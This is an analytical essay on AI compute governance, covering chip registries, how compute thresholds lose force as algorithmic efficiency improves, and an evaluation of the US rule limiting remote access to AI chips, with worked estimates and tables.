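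A registry would record who owns AI chips and when they change hands. It could be particularly useful against distributed training, which needs more hardware than a conventional run for the same result. Location checks could help keep the entries accurate. But even a registry that covers most chips could miss a dangerous number of them.

Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A registry that covered 99 per cent of them would miss 157,000. At 40 per cent of their top speed, about 7,800 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. Even if splitting the run across sites required six times as many operations, 47,000 would be enough. A registry should therefore report the number of missing chips as well as the percentage. The missing chips would probably have many different owners, so these figures do not show that anyone could gather them for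 a single run.

The agency could estimate that number by comparing the registry with manufacturers' sales records. It should also investigate whether a few buyers account for most of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips in China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 4 per cent of the world total, so a registry without access to those chips would probably cover no more than about 96 per cent.

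As a precedent for inspections, Rahman cites the short-notice visits that the United States and Russia made to each other's nuclear facilities, and puts the number at 18 a year. The random sample of small computing sites described above would require 505 visits. Inspections are therefore more likely to work for following up good leads than for general searches.

Whistleblowers could supply some of those leads without new technology or a database of lawful users. Rahman expects an operation with many sites to need more staff, any of whom might report it. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip export violations, and Rahman proposes a similar scheme for unauthorised training runs. The model is the US securities regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties.

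That programme's success against financial fraud is encouraging, but it does not show how many hidden training runs a similar scheme would expose. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. Rahman expects whistleblowing to work much less well against governments than against private groups. A technician who maintains eight chips may also not know that the chips are part of an illegal run, so the number of employees matters less than the number who know enough to report it.

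An independent team could test how well registries and inspections work by planting several groups of linked sites among ordinary ones. The sites could be small, because the test would measure whether investigators can find and connect them. The agency should measure how many whole operations the investigators proved, how long they took, and how many lawful owners they investigated by mistake. It should count an operation as missed if they proved it only after the training would have finished.

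Whistleblowing is harder to test in this way because people in an authorised exercise have no crime to report and don't risk losing their jobs. The evidence would have to come from real tips, including how many revealed a violation officials did not already know about.

The planted tests could also show whether a compulsory registry was necessary, if a second team of investigators used only tips and purchase records. If that team proved as many operations in time as the team with the registry, the tests would give the agency no evidence that it needed a record of every chip owner.

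## Efficiency gains and the life of a compute threshold

A compute threshold can stop working even when everyone obeys the law and nobody hides anything through smuggling, disguised training or scattered sites. Suppose developers must report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a model currently needs a run of that size to give real help with a cyberattack. If better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds in a year, a developer could build an equally capable model with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP without having to report it. Officials would not hear of the model even if every chip were registered and every power meter accurate.

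Falls of this kind are normal in AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that classifies photographs with 93 per cent accuracy. Training one cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of such savings comes from cheaper hardware, which does not change how many operations a training run needs. The rest comes from more efficient algorithms, which reduce that number. How long a threshold stays useful depends mainly on how fast algorithmic efficiency rises.

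### Three estimates of the yearly gain

In the best-known estimate, the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) bases this estimate on more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The paper starts from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters and the amount of text it was trained on. It then adds a yearly growth factor to both the parameters and the text, treating later models as if they were larger and trained on more text than they were.

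Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then assumed that

C = k ln(F) + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training computation in FLOP and b reflects the quality of its methods. To estimate k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama series, because models in one family share methods and data and differ mainly in computation. This gave k = 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

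The range around that figure is 1 to 50, largely because k depends on only 12 models. One Llama family implies a gain of 4 and another implies a gain of 20. When the researchers followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was 9.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper uses a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For a given score on an index of ten tests, it identifies the first model to reach that score and each later model that did so with less training computation than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly gain at that score. Across 12 scores, the median gain was 16× a year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60×.

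### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 estimate is best read as historical, because its data end in 2023, before developers put much effort into training models to reason at length. It also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The 2025 estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues concerns the most capable models and excludes those known to be distilled, meaning trained on a larger model's outputs.

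MIRI instead measured catch-up, or how quickly others can match a known capability with less computation. Followers can learn from the leader's outputs, and they know the goal is achievable. Catch-up is the more relevant measure for a threshold, because the concern is that a capability officials already know about will come to require less computation than the limit.

It is also the noisiest, with gains at individual scores ranging from 2 to 30,000 a year. At one score the line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less computation. The difference arose because Grok 3 had used a great deal of computing power for its ability, not because anyone had transformed training methods in a week.

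A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the result depended on models like Grok 3. When the analysis was rerun without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune new models for popular tests.

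The lower estimates have weaknesses too. The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* makes efficiency depend only on the year, so it treats all laboratories as equally efficient at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by a co-author of that paper, acknowledges that this could bias the result substantially in either direction. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists the threefold figure alongside a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another estimate of about 3. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the last estimate is based on the prices people pay to run models, not on the cost of training them.

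Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It attributes much of the gain to better training data. Some of the remaining gain may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older language models with transformers, the design used in nearly all current language models. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The paper attributes 72 per cent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers.

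If this pattern holds for large runs, efficiency improves in occasional jumps, and small developers benefit less than large ones. Whether it holds is very uncertain, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP threshold.

### How long a threshold lasts

Let T be the number of operations that a capability needs today, g the yearly gain in efficiency, and H the largest run that an actor can carry out without being monitored. After t years the capability needs T/g^t operations. The actor can reach it once T/g^t has fallen to H, and solving for t gives

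t = ln(T/H) / ln(g).

The table uses T = 10^26 and H = 10^24. H is about the compute of 1,000 H100s running for 29 days, or twice that of the Covenant-72B run.

| Yearly gain | Source | Years until H is enough | Years if H doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 1.3 |
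| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The formula treats H as fixed, but H grows as chips get cheaper and groups raise more money. The last column accounts for this growth. If H grows by a factor of h each year, the denominator becomes ln(g) + ln(h). Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips have doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, so H would double annually only if a group also spent more each year. Decentralised training runs have been growing roughly 20-fold a year. If H grew at that rate, even the slowest efficiency gain in the table would leave only 1.1 years.

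H also depends on the actor. For a small group, it is limited by the chips the group can gather. A rich company can lawfully train anything just below the reporting threshold without telling anyone, so its H is the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the capability also needs 10^26, the delay is close to zero. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25, the delay would be 2.1 years at a gain of 3 and about seven months at a gain of 60. A threshold therefore has to be well below the computation needed for the capability it is supposed to reveal.

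The formula also assumes a steady gain that is the same for every capability. Even if that were true, Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 would put the delay in the table's example between 1.2 and 6.6 years. An agency that justified a register of chip users by assuming a four-year delay would be relying on one of the slowest estimates of efficiency gains available, and should have to explain that choice.

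Making predictions and checking them is one way to improve on these estimates. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on MIRI's chosen index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. MIRI predicted that within a year a model would score 65 with around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold gain. That date has passed, so anyone with scores from the same version of the index can check the prediction. But MIRI's 80 per cent range ran from a 2-fold to a 200-fold gain, so a result inside it would not show whether 3-fold or 20-fold was the better estimate. An agency would need a narrower forecast about a capability that it worries about.

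### Distillation, open models and computation at the time of use

Distillation can reproduce a capability with far less computation than the original developer needed. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and took 3 per cent of the computation used to train the teacher. At that rate, a capability that had needed 10^26 FLOP would need 3 × 10^24. Ansari notes that a developer could therefore sell a model trained below a threshold after training its teacher above it. If the developer reported the teacher's training run, the report would still disclose the teacher, but not the models that others later distilled from it.

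When a developer publishes a model's weights, the delay ends for everyone with enough hardware to run the model. Publication is irreversible, as Pilz and colleagues point out, and how much it shortens the delay depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In the data behind *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the closed model Grok 4 was the first to pass a score of 65, in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose weights are public, passed it 82 days later, with 38 per cent of the training computation that would trigger the EU's threshold. The data omit closed models with no estimate of training computation, so the true lag may have been longer.

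Evidence from 2026 suggests that strong open models still take fairly little computation to train. If one Blackwell does the work of 2.5 H100s, Unemployment Labs' estimates of chips and training time imply that the open Chinese models it examined each took between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. All would be well below 10^26, and some might be below the EU's threshold. These estimates are uncertain and do not show how many months the models trail the leaders, so an agency that relied on that delay would have to track it separately.

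A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this might let a model trained below a threshold match one trained above it. The paper reproduces results from ARC Prize's test of abstract puzzles, in which performance kept improving as computation rose 10,000-fold. But it notes that older models reach a plateau, and that getting past one takes substantial research. A model at the level of GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times more computation.

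If this extra work multiplied computation by 10,000, a reply that normally takes one H100 a quarter of a second would occupy the chip for about 42 minutes. That would still fall below any cluster threshold. A million such replies a day would take about 29,000 chips, which a regulator could detect. Monitoring is therefore better suited to detecting large-scale use than a single dangerous answer. A threshold that also counted computation at the time of use would depend on what each customer did with the model, so applying it would require collecting much more information about lawful users.

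### The dispute over thresholds

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Many small models now beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

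Such examples are good evidence that size does not determine ability, but weaker evidence about the computation used in training. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as many training operations as one with 160 billion if its developer trains it on 20 times as much text. Comparing parameter counts can therefore exaggerate how far a small model falls below a threshold measured in FLOP.

Pilz and colleagues accept that efficiency gains spread capabilities to more developers, which they call the access effect. But they argue that there is also a performance effect, because the methods that let a small developer match last year's best model also let the largest developers build a better one. If a sixfold efficiency gain makes a run of 10^24 FLOP as good as an earlier run of 6 × 10^24, it also makes a run of 10^26 as good as an earlier run of 6 × 10^26. The large developer still has a hundredfold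 advantage, and the gap grows if it increases its spending faster or keeps its best methods secret. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece published when GPT-4 was current, similarly argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation.

The lead can still shrink on tasks where a model can get close to perfect, because more computation then adds little and others catch up. Some dangerous abilities may also never need a large training run. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

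Hooker's criticism is strongest when the aim is to find every model with a particular dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues have the better case when the aim is to find the developers likely to discover new dangerous abilities. The choice matters because the first aim favors a lower threshold and the second a higher one.

A compute threshold has to rise to keep targeting developers at the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more developers who are no longer at the frontier. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to stay at a chosen percentile of the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk.

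A compute threshold has to fall as efficiency improves if it is to track a fixed capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends thresholds as one tool among many, recommends more research on "effective compute", which multiplies the operations in a run by the efficiency gained since a base year. If the limit stayed at 10^26 FLOP of effective compute and efficiency grew by a factor of 3 a year, the actual limit after two years would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 11,000 H100s running for 29 days. If efficiency grew by a factor of 60 a year, it would be 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 28 H100s for the same period. Nobody knows the rate well enough to choose between these limits, and the lower one would cover many university groups and small companies. Ansari cites a warning that lowering thresholds to catch small dangerous models would seriously disrupt harmless research and business.

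An agency could use a rising threshold to decide which developers must test new models, and could test models directly for known dangers. It would then have no reason to register everyone who owns a few dozen chips.

### What the time gained must be used for

Since capabilities eventually spread, monitoring can at best gain time. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the interval between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. They want leading developers to test their models and share what they find, so that governments can prepare. Companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, for example, and developers could use their most advanced models to find software flaws before attackers do.

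A delay in which nobody does these things brings little benefit. Monitoring also cannot take credit for the whole delay, because small groups would lag behind anyway for lack of money and chips. If they could carry out a run of size H₀ without monitoring and only H₁ with it, monitoring adds

ln(H₀/H₁) / ln(g)

years. T has dropped out, so the time added does not depend on how demanding the capability is. A register that records chip purchases but stops nobody from using the chips leaves H unchanged and adds no time, although it may give officials earlier warning.

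Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP, and monitoring reduces the largest possible hidden run from 10^25 to 10^24. Once the capability appears, a government needs 24 months to confirm the danger, pass a rule and get DNA suppliers to install screening.

| Yearly gain | Delay without monitoring | Delay with monitoring | Is screening ready in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 50 months | Yes, either way |
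| 6 | 15 months | 31 months | Only with monitoring |
| 16 | 10 months | 20 months | No, either way |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months | No, either way |

Monitoring changes the outcome in only one row, at a gain of 6. At the slowest gain the defence would have been ready without it, and at the two fastest it comes too late. If the government could cut its preparation to 18 months, monitoring would also change the outcome at a gain of 16, so a faster response can make the same monitoring more useful.

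Publishing a model's weights could end any of these delays early. If, after five months, a developer released a model with the capability, every row of the table would end in failure. A government should therefore compare monitoring with a rule requiring the largest developers to test for specified dangers before publishing weights. Such a rule would restrict what a few companies could release, but it would not require records about everyone else who uses chips. It would not bind developers abroad or groups that trained the model themselves, so monitoring could still add time in those cases.

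Some dangers may have no good defence, however long the delay. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They also warn that protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might involve monitoring private communications. A government that used its extra time to set up such monitoring would have to show that this new intrusion was necessary too.

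## Judging the whole case before adoption and after

An official may have good estimates of a monitoring measure's coverage, its detection rate and how long it will stay useful, and still not know whether it is necessary. To decide, the official has to combine the estimates and compare the result with what milder measures would achieve. The agency also has to settle some matters before it sees any results.

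### From a claim to an estimate

The agency should begin by stating a claim that can be checked and could turn out to be false, such as "Within two years, restricted companies will rent no more than half as much computing power abroad as they do today." "Better visibility of the chip trade" is too vague, because any new record provides some visibility.

Next, the agency should decide what result would count as failure, which for this claim might be a fall of less than 20 per cent. A fall of 35 per cent would be inconclusive, so the agency should also decide beforehand what to do in that case. For example, the measure could lapse unless a second year of data settles the matter. The agency also needs to find out how much the companies rent before the measure begins, because this is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

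The third step is to estimate coverage, detection, response and duration. Response is the share of correctly flagged violations that officials act on in time to prevent the harm. Duration is how long the other three hold up as violators adapt and training methods improve.

The share of violations a scheme stops is the product of its coverage, detection and response rates. Suppose a scheme covers 70 per cent of violations and flags 90 per cent of those it covers, and officials act in time on half of the flags. They would stop about 32 per cent of all violations (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5), although the agency could truthfully report a detection rate of 90 per cent.

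| Improvement | Share of violations stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Detection rises from 90% to 99% | 35% |
| Coverage rises from 70% to 85% | 38% |
| Response rises from 50% to 80% | 50% |

In this example, adding investigators would help much more than improving the detector. A more sensitive detector could make things worse if it raised more false alarms. If detection rose to 95 per cent but investigators had so many flags that they acted in time on only a quarter of the real ones, the share stopped would fall to 17 per cent.

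The multiplication is valid only if the agency measures each rate on the cases that reach that stage. A detection rate measured in a laboratory may be too high for violators who know the scheme covers them. The uncertainty in the three rates also compounds. If coverage could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, detection from 70 to 95 and response from 30 to 70, the share stopped could be anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent. The extremes are unlikely, since all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction, but reporting only 32 per cent would hide how little the agency knew.

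Duration matters because the share stopped may decline over time. If it fell by a fifth each year, it would average 26 per cent over three years. If a measure is meant to delay the spread of a capability, the agency should also calculate how long the delay would be at several rates of efficiency gain.

### From the estimate to a verdict

The fourth step is to subtract what other means would achieve. Suppose existing enforcement already stops 20 per cent of violations. If the new scheme would stop all of the same violations, it adds only about 12 percentage points. If the two never stop the same violation, it adds the full 32. If they work independently, it adds 0.315 × 0.8, or about 25. The agency therefore needs to know which violations each would stop, because the two totals don't show the overlap.

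The agency should then compare the remainder with the intrusion. If there are 100 violations a year and the scheme keeps records on 5,000 lawful customers, the uncertainty in the overlap means that it records between about 160 and 430 lawful customers for each additional violation it stops. This ratio gives people who disagree about privacy the same facts to argue over, but it doesn't settle whether the scheme is proportionate, because it leaves out how much each record reveals and how much harm each violation would do. A more intrusive scheme should need a larger and better-supported remainder.

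Finally, the agency should publish what it can and give an independent reviewer the rest. It can usually publish its claim, its failure threshold, the rates at each stage and the number of cases they are based on. Customers' names and the signs that trigger a flag may have to stay secret. The reviewer should be able to choose which cases to examine, including failures, and should say publicly whether the secret evidence supports the agency's figures.

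### A limit on rented computing power

The US rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, so it is too new to have a record of results.

An exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A company is restricted if it has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. "Knowledge" includes being aware that this use is highly probable.

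Total processing performance, or TPP, measures a chip's top speed. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) defines it as twice the peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, times the number of bits in each operation. The rate is in trillions of steps per second, and the doubling reflects the two operations in each step. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 is about 15,800. Its exact score is 15,832, so the limit works out at

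12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758 H100s.

The newer B200, a Blackwell chip, scores 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit "notably low" because an earlier rule that the government never enforced would have let exporters ship more than twice as much without a licence.

The limit seems less low when compared with the training runs that worry the government. Unemployment Labs estimated that recent Chinese models were each trained on 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. A developer that rented 333 B200s, just within the limit, could match the smallest of those runs in three to four and a half months. Matching the largest would take 18 to 27 months, and the model might be out of date by then. The rule therefore seems better suited to slowing large runs than to preventing small ones.

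To show that it lacks "knowledge", an exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers. These checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the restricted countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), they must also take account of unrestricted customers that train models for restricted companies or provide models to them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, officials presume the exporter knew of a restricted use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first.

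According to the National Law Review, a data centre still needs authorisation if it starts giving restricted companies access above the limit after delivery, even if the chips never move. The exporter must warn the buyer about this requirement at the time of sale.

The "linked data centers" clause prevents an operator from avoiding the limit simply by dividing chips among buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Two linked sites that each give a Chinese company 400 H100s would therefore together exceed the limit.

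The clause applies less clearly to distributed training among unrelated owners, as in the Covenant-72B run, because their sites may not share resources in the way the definition describes.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also point out that the rule's definition does not make clear whether a data centre must add together the access it gives to separate restricted customers. If it must, 76 customers with ten H100s each would exceed the limit, so the data centre would have to check even its small customers. If not, checks on the few customers that rent hundreds of chips might be enough. The government could make the rule less intrusive by choosing the second reading, but the checks would then miss restricted companies that rented small amounts and worked together.

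### What evidence the government offers

The government has described the rule's aim in several ways. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the export-control agency, said the rule was designed to ensure that nobody could circumvent existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. In the rule's summary, the agency predicts only that the restrictions "will undermine the ability" of restricted companies to train advanced models on American chips. A few paragraphs later, it states that the rule "prevents the use" of certain chips at a scale suitable for training or running such models, and links this to weapons, spying and cyberattacks.

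These claims need different evidence. One large hidden rental would disprove the claim that nobody can circumvent the restrictions, while a modest fall in rentals would support the claim that the rule undermines the companies' ability to train. Neither result would show that a weapons programme had slowed. The summary and the opening of the background section give no figures for any of these effects and no result that would count as failure.

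They also give no diversion rates for the five countries where most shipments now need a licence, which the agency says present a "higher-than-normal" risk. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) attributes the choice of countries to concerns about unauthorised diversion. The Megaspeed case and the gap in customs records provide outside evidence for Singapore and Malaysia. The National Law Review notes that Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Lawful data centres import chips too, so this is not evidence of diversion, and it does not explain why Brazil is on the list.

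There is good evidence that the rental trade exists. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the part that can train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third of the total, so the size of the trade remains uncertain. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas. The agency may have better figures, and if it recorded the amounts, it has the starting figure that a later evaluation would need.

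Coverage is plausibly high because the rule applies to data centres in every foreign country. It does not apply to those in the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, industry insiders say that Chinese companies are already exploring access to American and European data centres through local firms without obvious ties to China. The insiders expect large clusters to be hard to find this way.

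Nobody has published a detection rate. Data centres should be more willing to answer if a refusal creates a presumption that the exporter knew of a restricted use, but their answers could still be false. The exemption for systems that only recommend products or content is a further problem, because officials may need to know what a customer's chips are doing to check that they are used exclusively for such a system. A power meter might not help, because developers train recommendation systems too. Customer checks could therefore lead to demands for workload monitoring, which would have to be shown to be necessary in its own right.

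How the agency will respond is also unknown. ChinaTalk reports that it expects about 100 additional licence applications a year and will review them case by case, but has not stated which factors it will consider. If it approved nearly all of them, Chinese companies would keep most of their access. Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, but the rule does not expressly define the phrase.

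Early signs suggest that the rule is deterring some business. Hindustan Times reports that bankers were reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips that the Singapore company Aolani Cloud would have used to serve ByteDance. Daniel Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access by Chinese AI laboratories. The news report covers one deal and relies on one unnamed source, and Nishball's claim is a forecast. Both are consistent with the rule having a large effect, but they don't measure its size.

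ChinaTalk's estimate that the rule could add about six months to the American lead is the most specific prediction, and it depends on enforcement. If the rule stopped only 32 per cent of the rented computing power, as in the invented example above, China would lose about 6 per cent of its total computing power and around a tenth of the computing power it can use for its most advanced models.

Any effect might be short-lived, for legal as well as technical reasons. WilmerHale notes that the agency had advised that computing services were not subject to its regulations, and had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to restrict remote access. A court could therefore strike down part of the rule before anyone knew whether it worked. Chinese companies may also come to need rented chips less. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on chips from the Chinese manufacturer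 Huawei.

### What the rule adds to earlier restrictions

An official judging what the rule contributes has to compare it with a restriction that already existed. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to supply companies headquartered in China, even at sites elsewhere. The agency now says that this older control also applied when a restricted company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. Many companies had not read the control that way, and the agency has invited those that broke it to report themselves.

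If the agency's reading is right, the new rule adds little at small data centres. In a data centre with 1,500 H100s, the older control already applied to a Chinese company that used more than 750. In one with 100,000, the same company could have used 50,000 before it became the main user, while the new limit is 758. The rule should therefore add the most for any one customer at large data centres, which are also the most useful for training.

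Nvidia had also imposed a milder restriction, telling data centres in early November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. At a site with 100,000 H100s, Chinese customers might still use about 49,000, enough to complete a training run at the EU threshold in six days. This is the government's strongest argument that it needed a stricter rule, because the milder measures allow extensive access even if everyone obeys them. But it does not show how much less computing power Chinese companies will actually obtain.

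| Part of the case | Mark | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted companies rent much of their computing power abroad | Shown, but the amount is uncertain | The government's own map of rentals |
| A result that would count as failure | Unknown | A published target, date and starting figure |
| Coverage | Plausible | The share of rented chips in data centres subject to the rule |
| Detection | Unknown | Independent tests of the customer checks |
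| Response | Unknown | The share of requested computing power that officials refuse, and how quickly they act on violations |
| Duration | Unknown | The same measurements repeated every year |
| A gain over milder measures | Plausible | A count of rentals that the older control and Nvidia's condition would have allowed |
| A gain large enough to justify the intrusion | Unknown | The number of lawful customers checked for each additional violation stopped |

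### Whether proof must come first

People who want proof before adoption can point to how long programmes survive. The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records continued for 22 months after the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its findings. By the time anyone evaluates a measure, officials have built routines around it and companies have paid for compliance. Ending it is also politically risky, because people may blame whoever ended it for the next attack but rarely blame anyone for keeping an unnecessary database.

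This worry is more serious because export rules usually take effect before the public comments on them. The November rule took effect on publication, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027, two months later, as the last day for comments. In another notice from the same month, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS cites a 2018 law as allowing it to change its export rules without asking for comments first. The government therefore doesn't have to give outsiders a chance to challenge the evidence before such a rule takes effect.

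Defenders of provisional adoption reply that some evidence is available only once a scheme is operating. Laboratory tests can show whether a power meter works, but not how many data centres will answer questions about their customers, or where those customers will go if they lose access. A trial in one country might mislead, because restricted companies could rent computing power in another. Waiting is also risky, because nobody can take back a model that a company has trained in the meantime.

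They can also point out that export rules do not always last. The notice of November 2026 extended the suspension of a rule that the agency had published in September 2025 and suspended within two months. The agency also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier set of limits on chip exports that it had never enforced. These cases show that the agency can stop a rule quickly, but not that it would stop one because the rule had failed. A rule that nobody enforces also produces no evidence of its effect.

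Suppose a measure imposes a burden of 4 units a year in money and lost privacy, and has a 30 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 10 units a year. If it works, its net benefit over ten years is 60 units.

| Approach | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A free and reliable one-year trial, then adoption if it works | 0.3 × 54 | +16.2 |
| Adoption at once, ending after a year if it fails | 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 4 | +15.2 |
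| Adoption at once, continuing even if it fails | 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 | −10 |

If a trial can show whether the measure works, waiting for the trial is slightly better in this example, though a higher chance of success or a slower trial would make it better to adopt at once. If only operating the measure can show this, provisional adoption is much better than doing nothing, provided that the government would end the measure if it failed. If the chance of the government ending a failed measure after the first year is below 40 per cent, it would do better not to start.

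A measure should therefore be shown to work before it is adopted if a trial or planted test could provide the proof within a reasonable time, or if the intrusion would be hard to undo. Taps on network cables meet both conditions. Testers could try them in a few data centres with the owners' consent, and a leak of a company's secrets cannot be reversed. Provisional adoption is justified when delay would do serious harm, only operating the measure can provide the missing evidence, and someone other than the agency has the power to end the measure if it fails.

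The November rule comes close to meeting the conditions for provisional adoption. Its records mainly cover who owns and controls data-centre customers, which is sensitive information but less so than models or training data, and we can learn how the rental market will respond only by operating the rule. Its weakness is that it won't necessarily expire. "Interim" means that the rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, not that it is temporary. Congress could set an expiry date and require an independent evaluation before any renewal, using the 2026 map of rentals as the starting point.

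### How assessments go wrong

An assessment of the rule could easily count the wrong things. If 200 licence applications arrived in the first year instead of the expected 100, officials might report twice the impact, even though many could come from cautious companies that did not need a licence. One way to catch this error is to ask what the figure would be if nobody were breaking the rule. The numbers of applications, monthly reports and completed customer checks might hardly change, so they are weak evidence of violations.

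Selected success stories are easy to recognise because they leave out the total number of cases, as with the 54 events that officials cited in support of the NSA's programmes. The Aolani financing could become such a story. To judge what it proves, a reviewer would need a list of all the planned data centres with large Chinese customers and what happened to each. If bankers had reconsidered one plan but gone ahead with 30 others, the effect would be small even though the story was true.

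Officials can also change a rule's aim after seeing the results. If the customer checks did not reduce rentals but gave officials a much better picture of who owns the world's data centres, they might defend the rule as a source of intelligence. A sign of this error is that the evaluation uses a measure of success missing from the documents that launched the rule. The new benefit may be real, but to justify the rule on that basis, the agency would have to compare it with milder ways of getting the same information.

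The hardest error to notice is testing a measure only on people who cooperate. Suppose officials send questions to 1,000 data centres, 900 answer, and investigators find violations at nine of those, or 1 per cent. If 30 per cent of the 100 that did not answer were also breaking the rule, the assessment would have found fewer than a quarter of the 39 violators. Signs of this error include totals that leave out non-responders and tests in which every participant was a volunteer.

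The November rule treats silence as a warning sign, which gives officials a reason to look at those 100 data centres, but it does not similarly protect against data centres that answer falsely. An evaluation should therefore report results separately for data centres that answered and those that refused, and investigators should check a random sample of the answers against sources that the data centres do not control.
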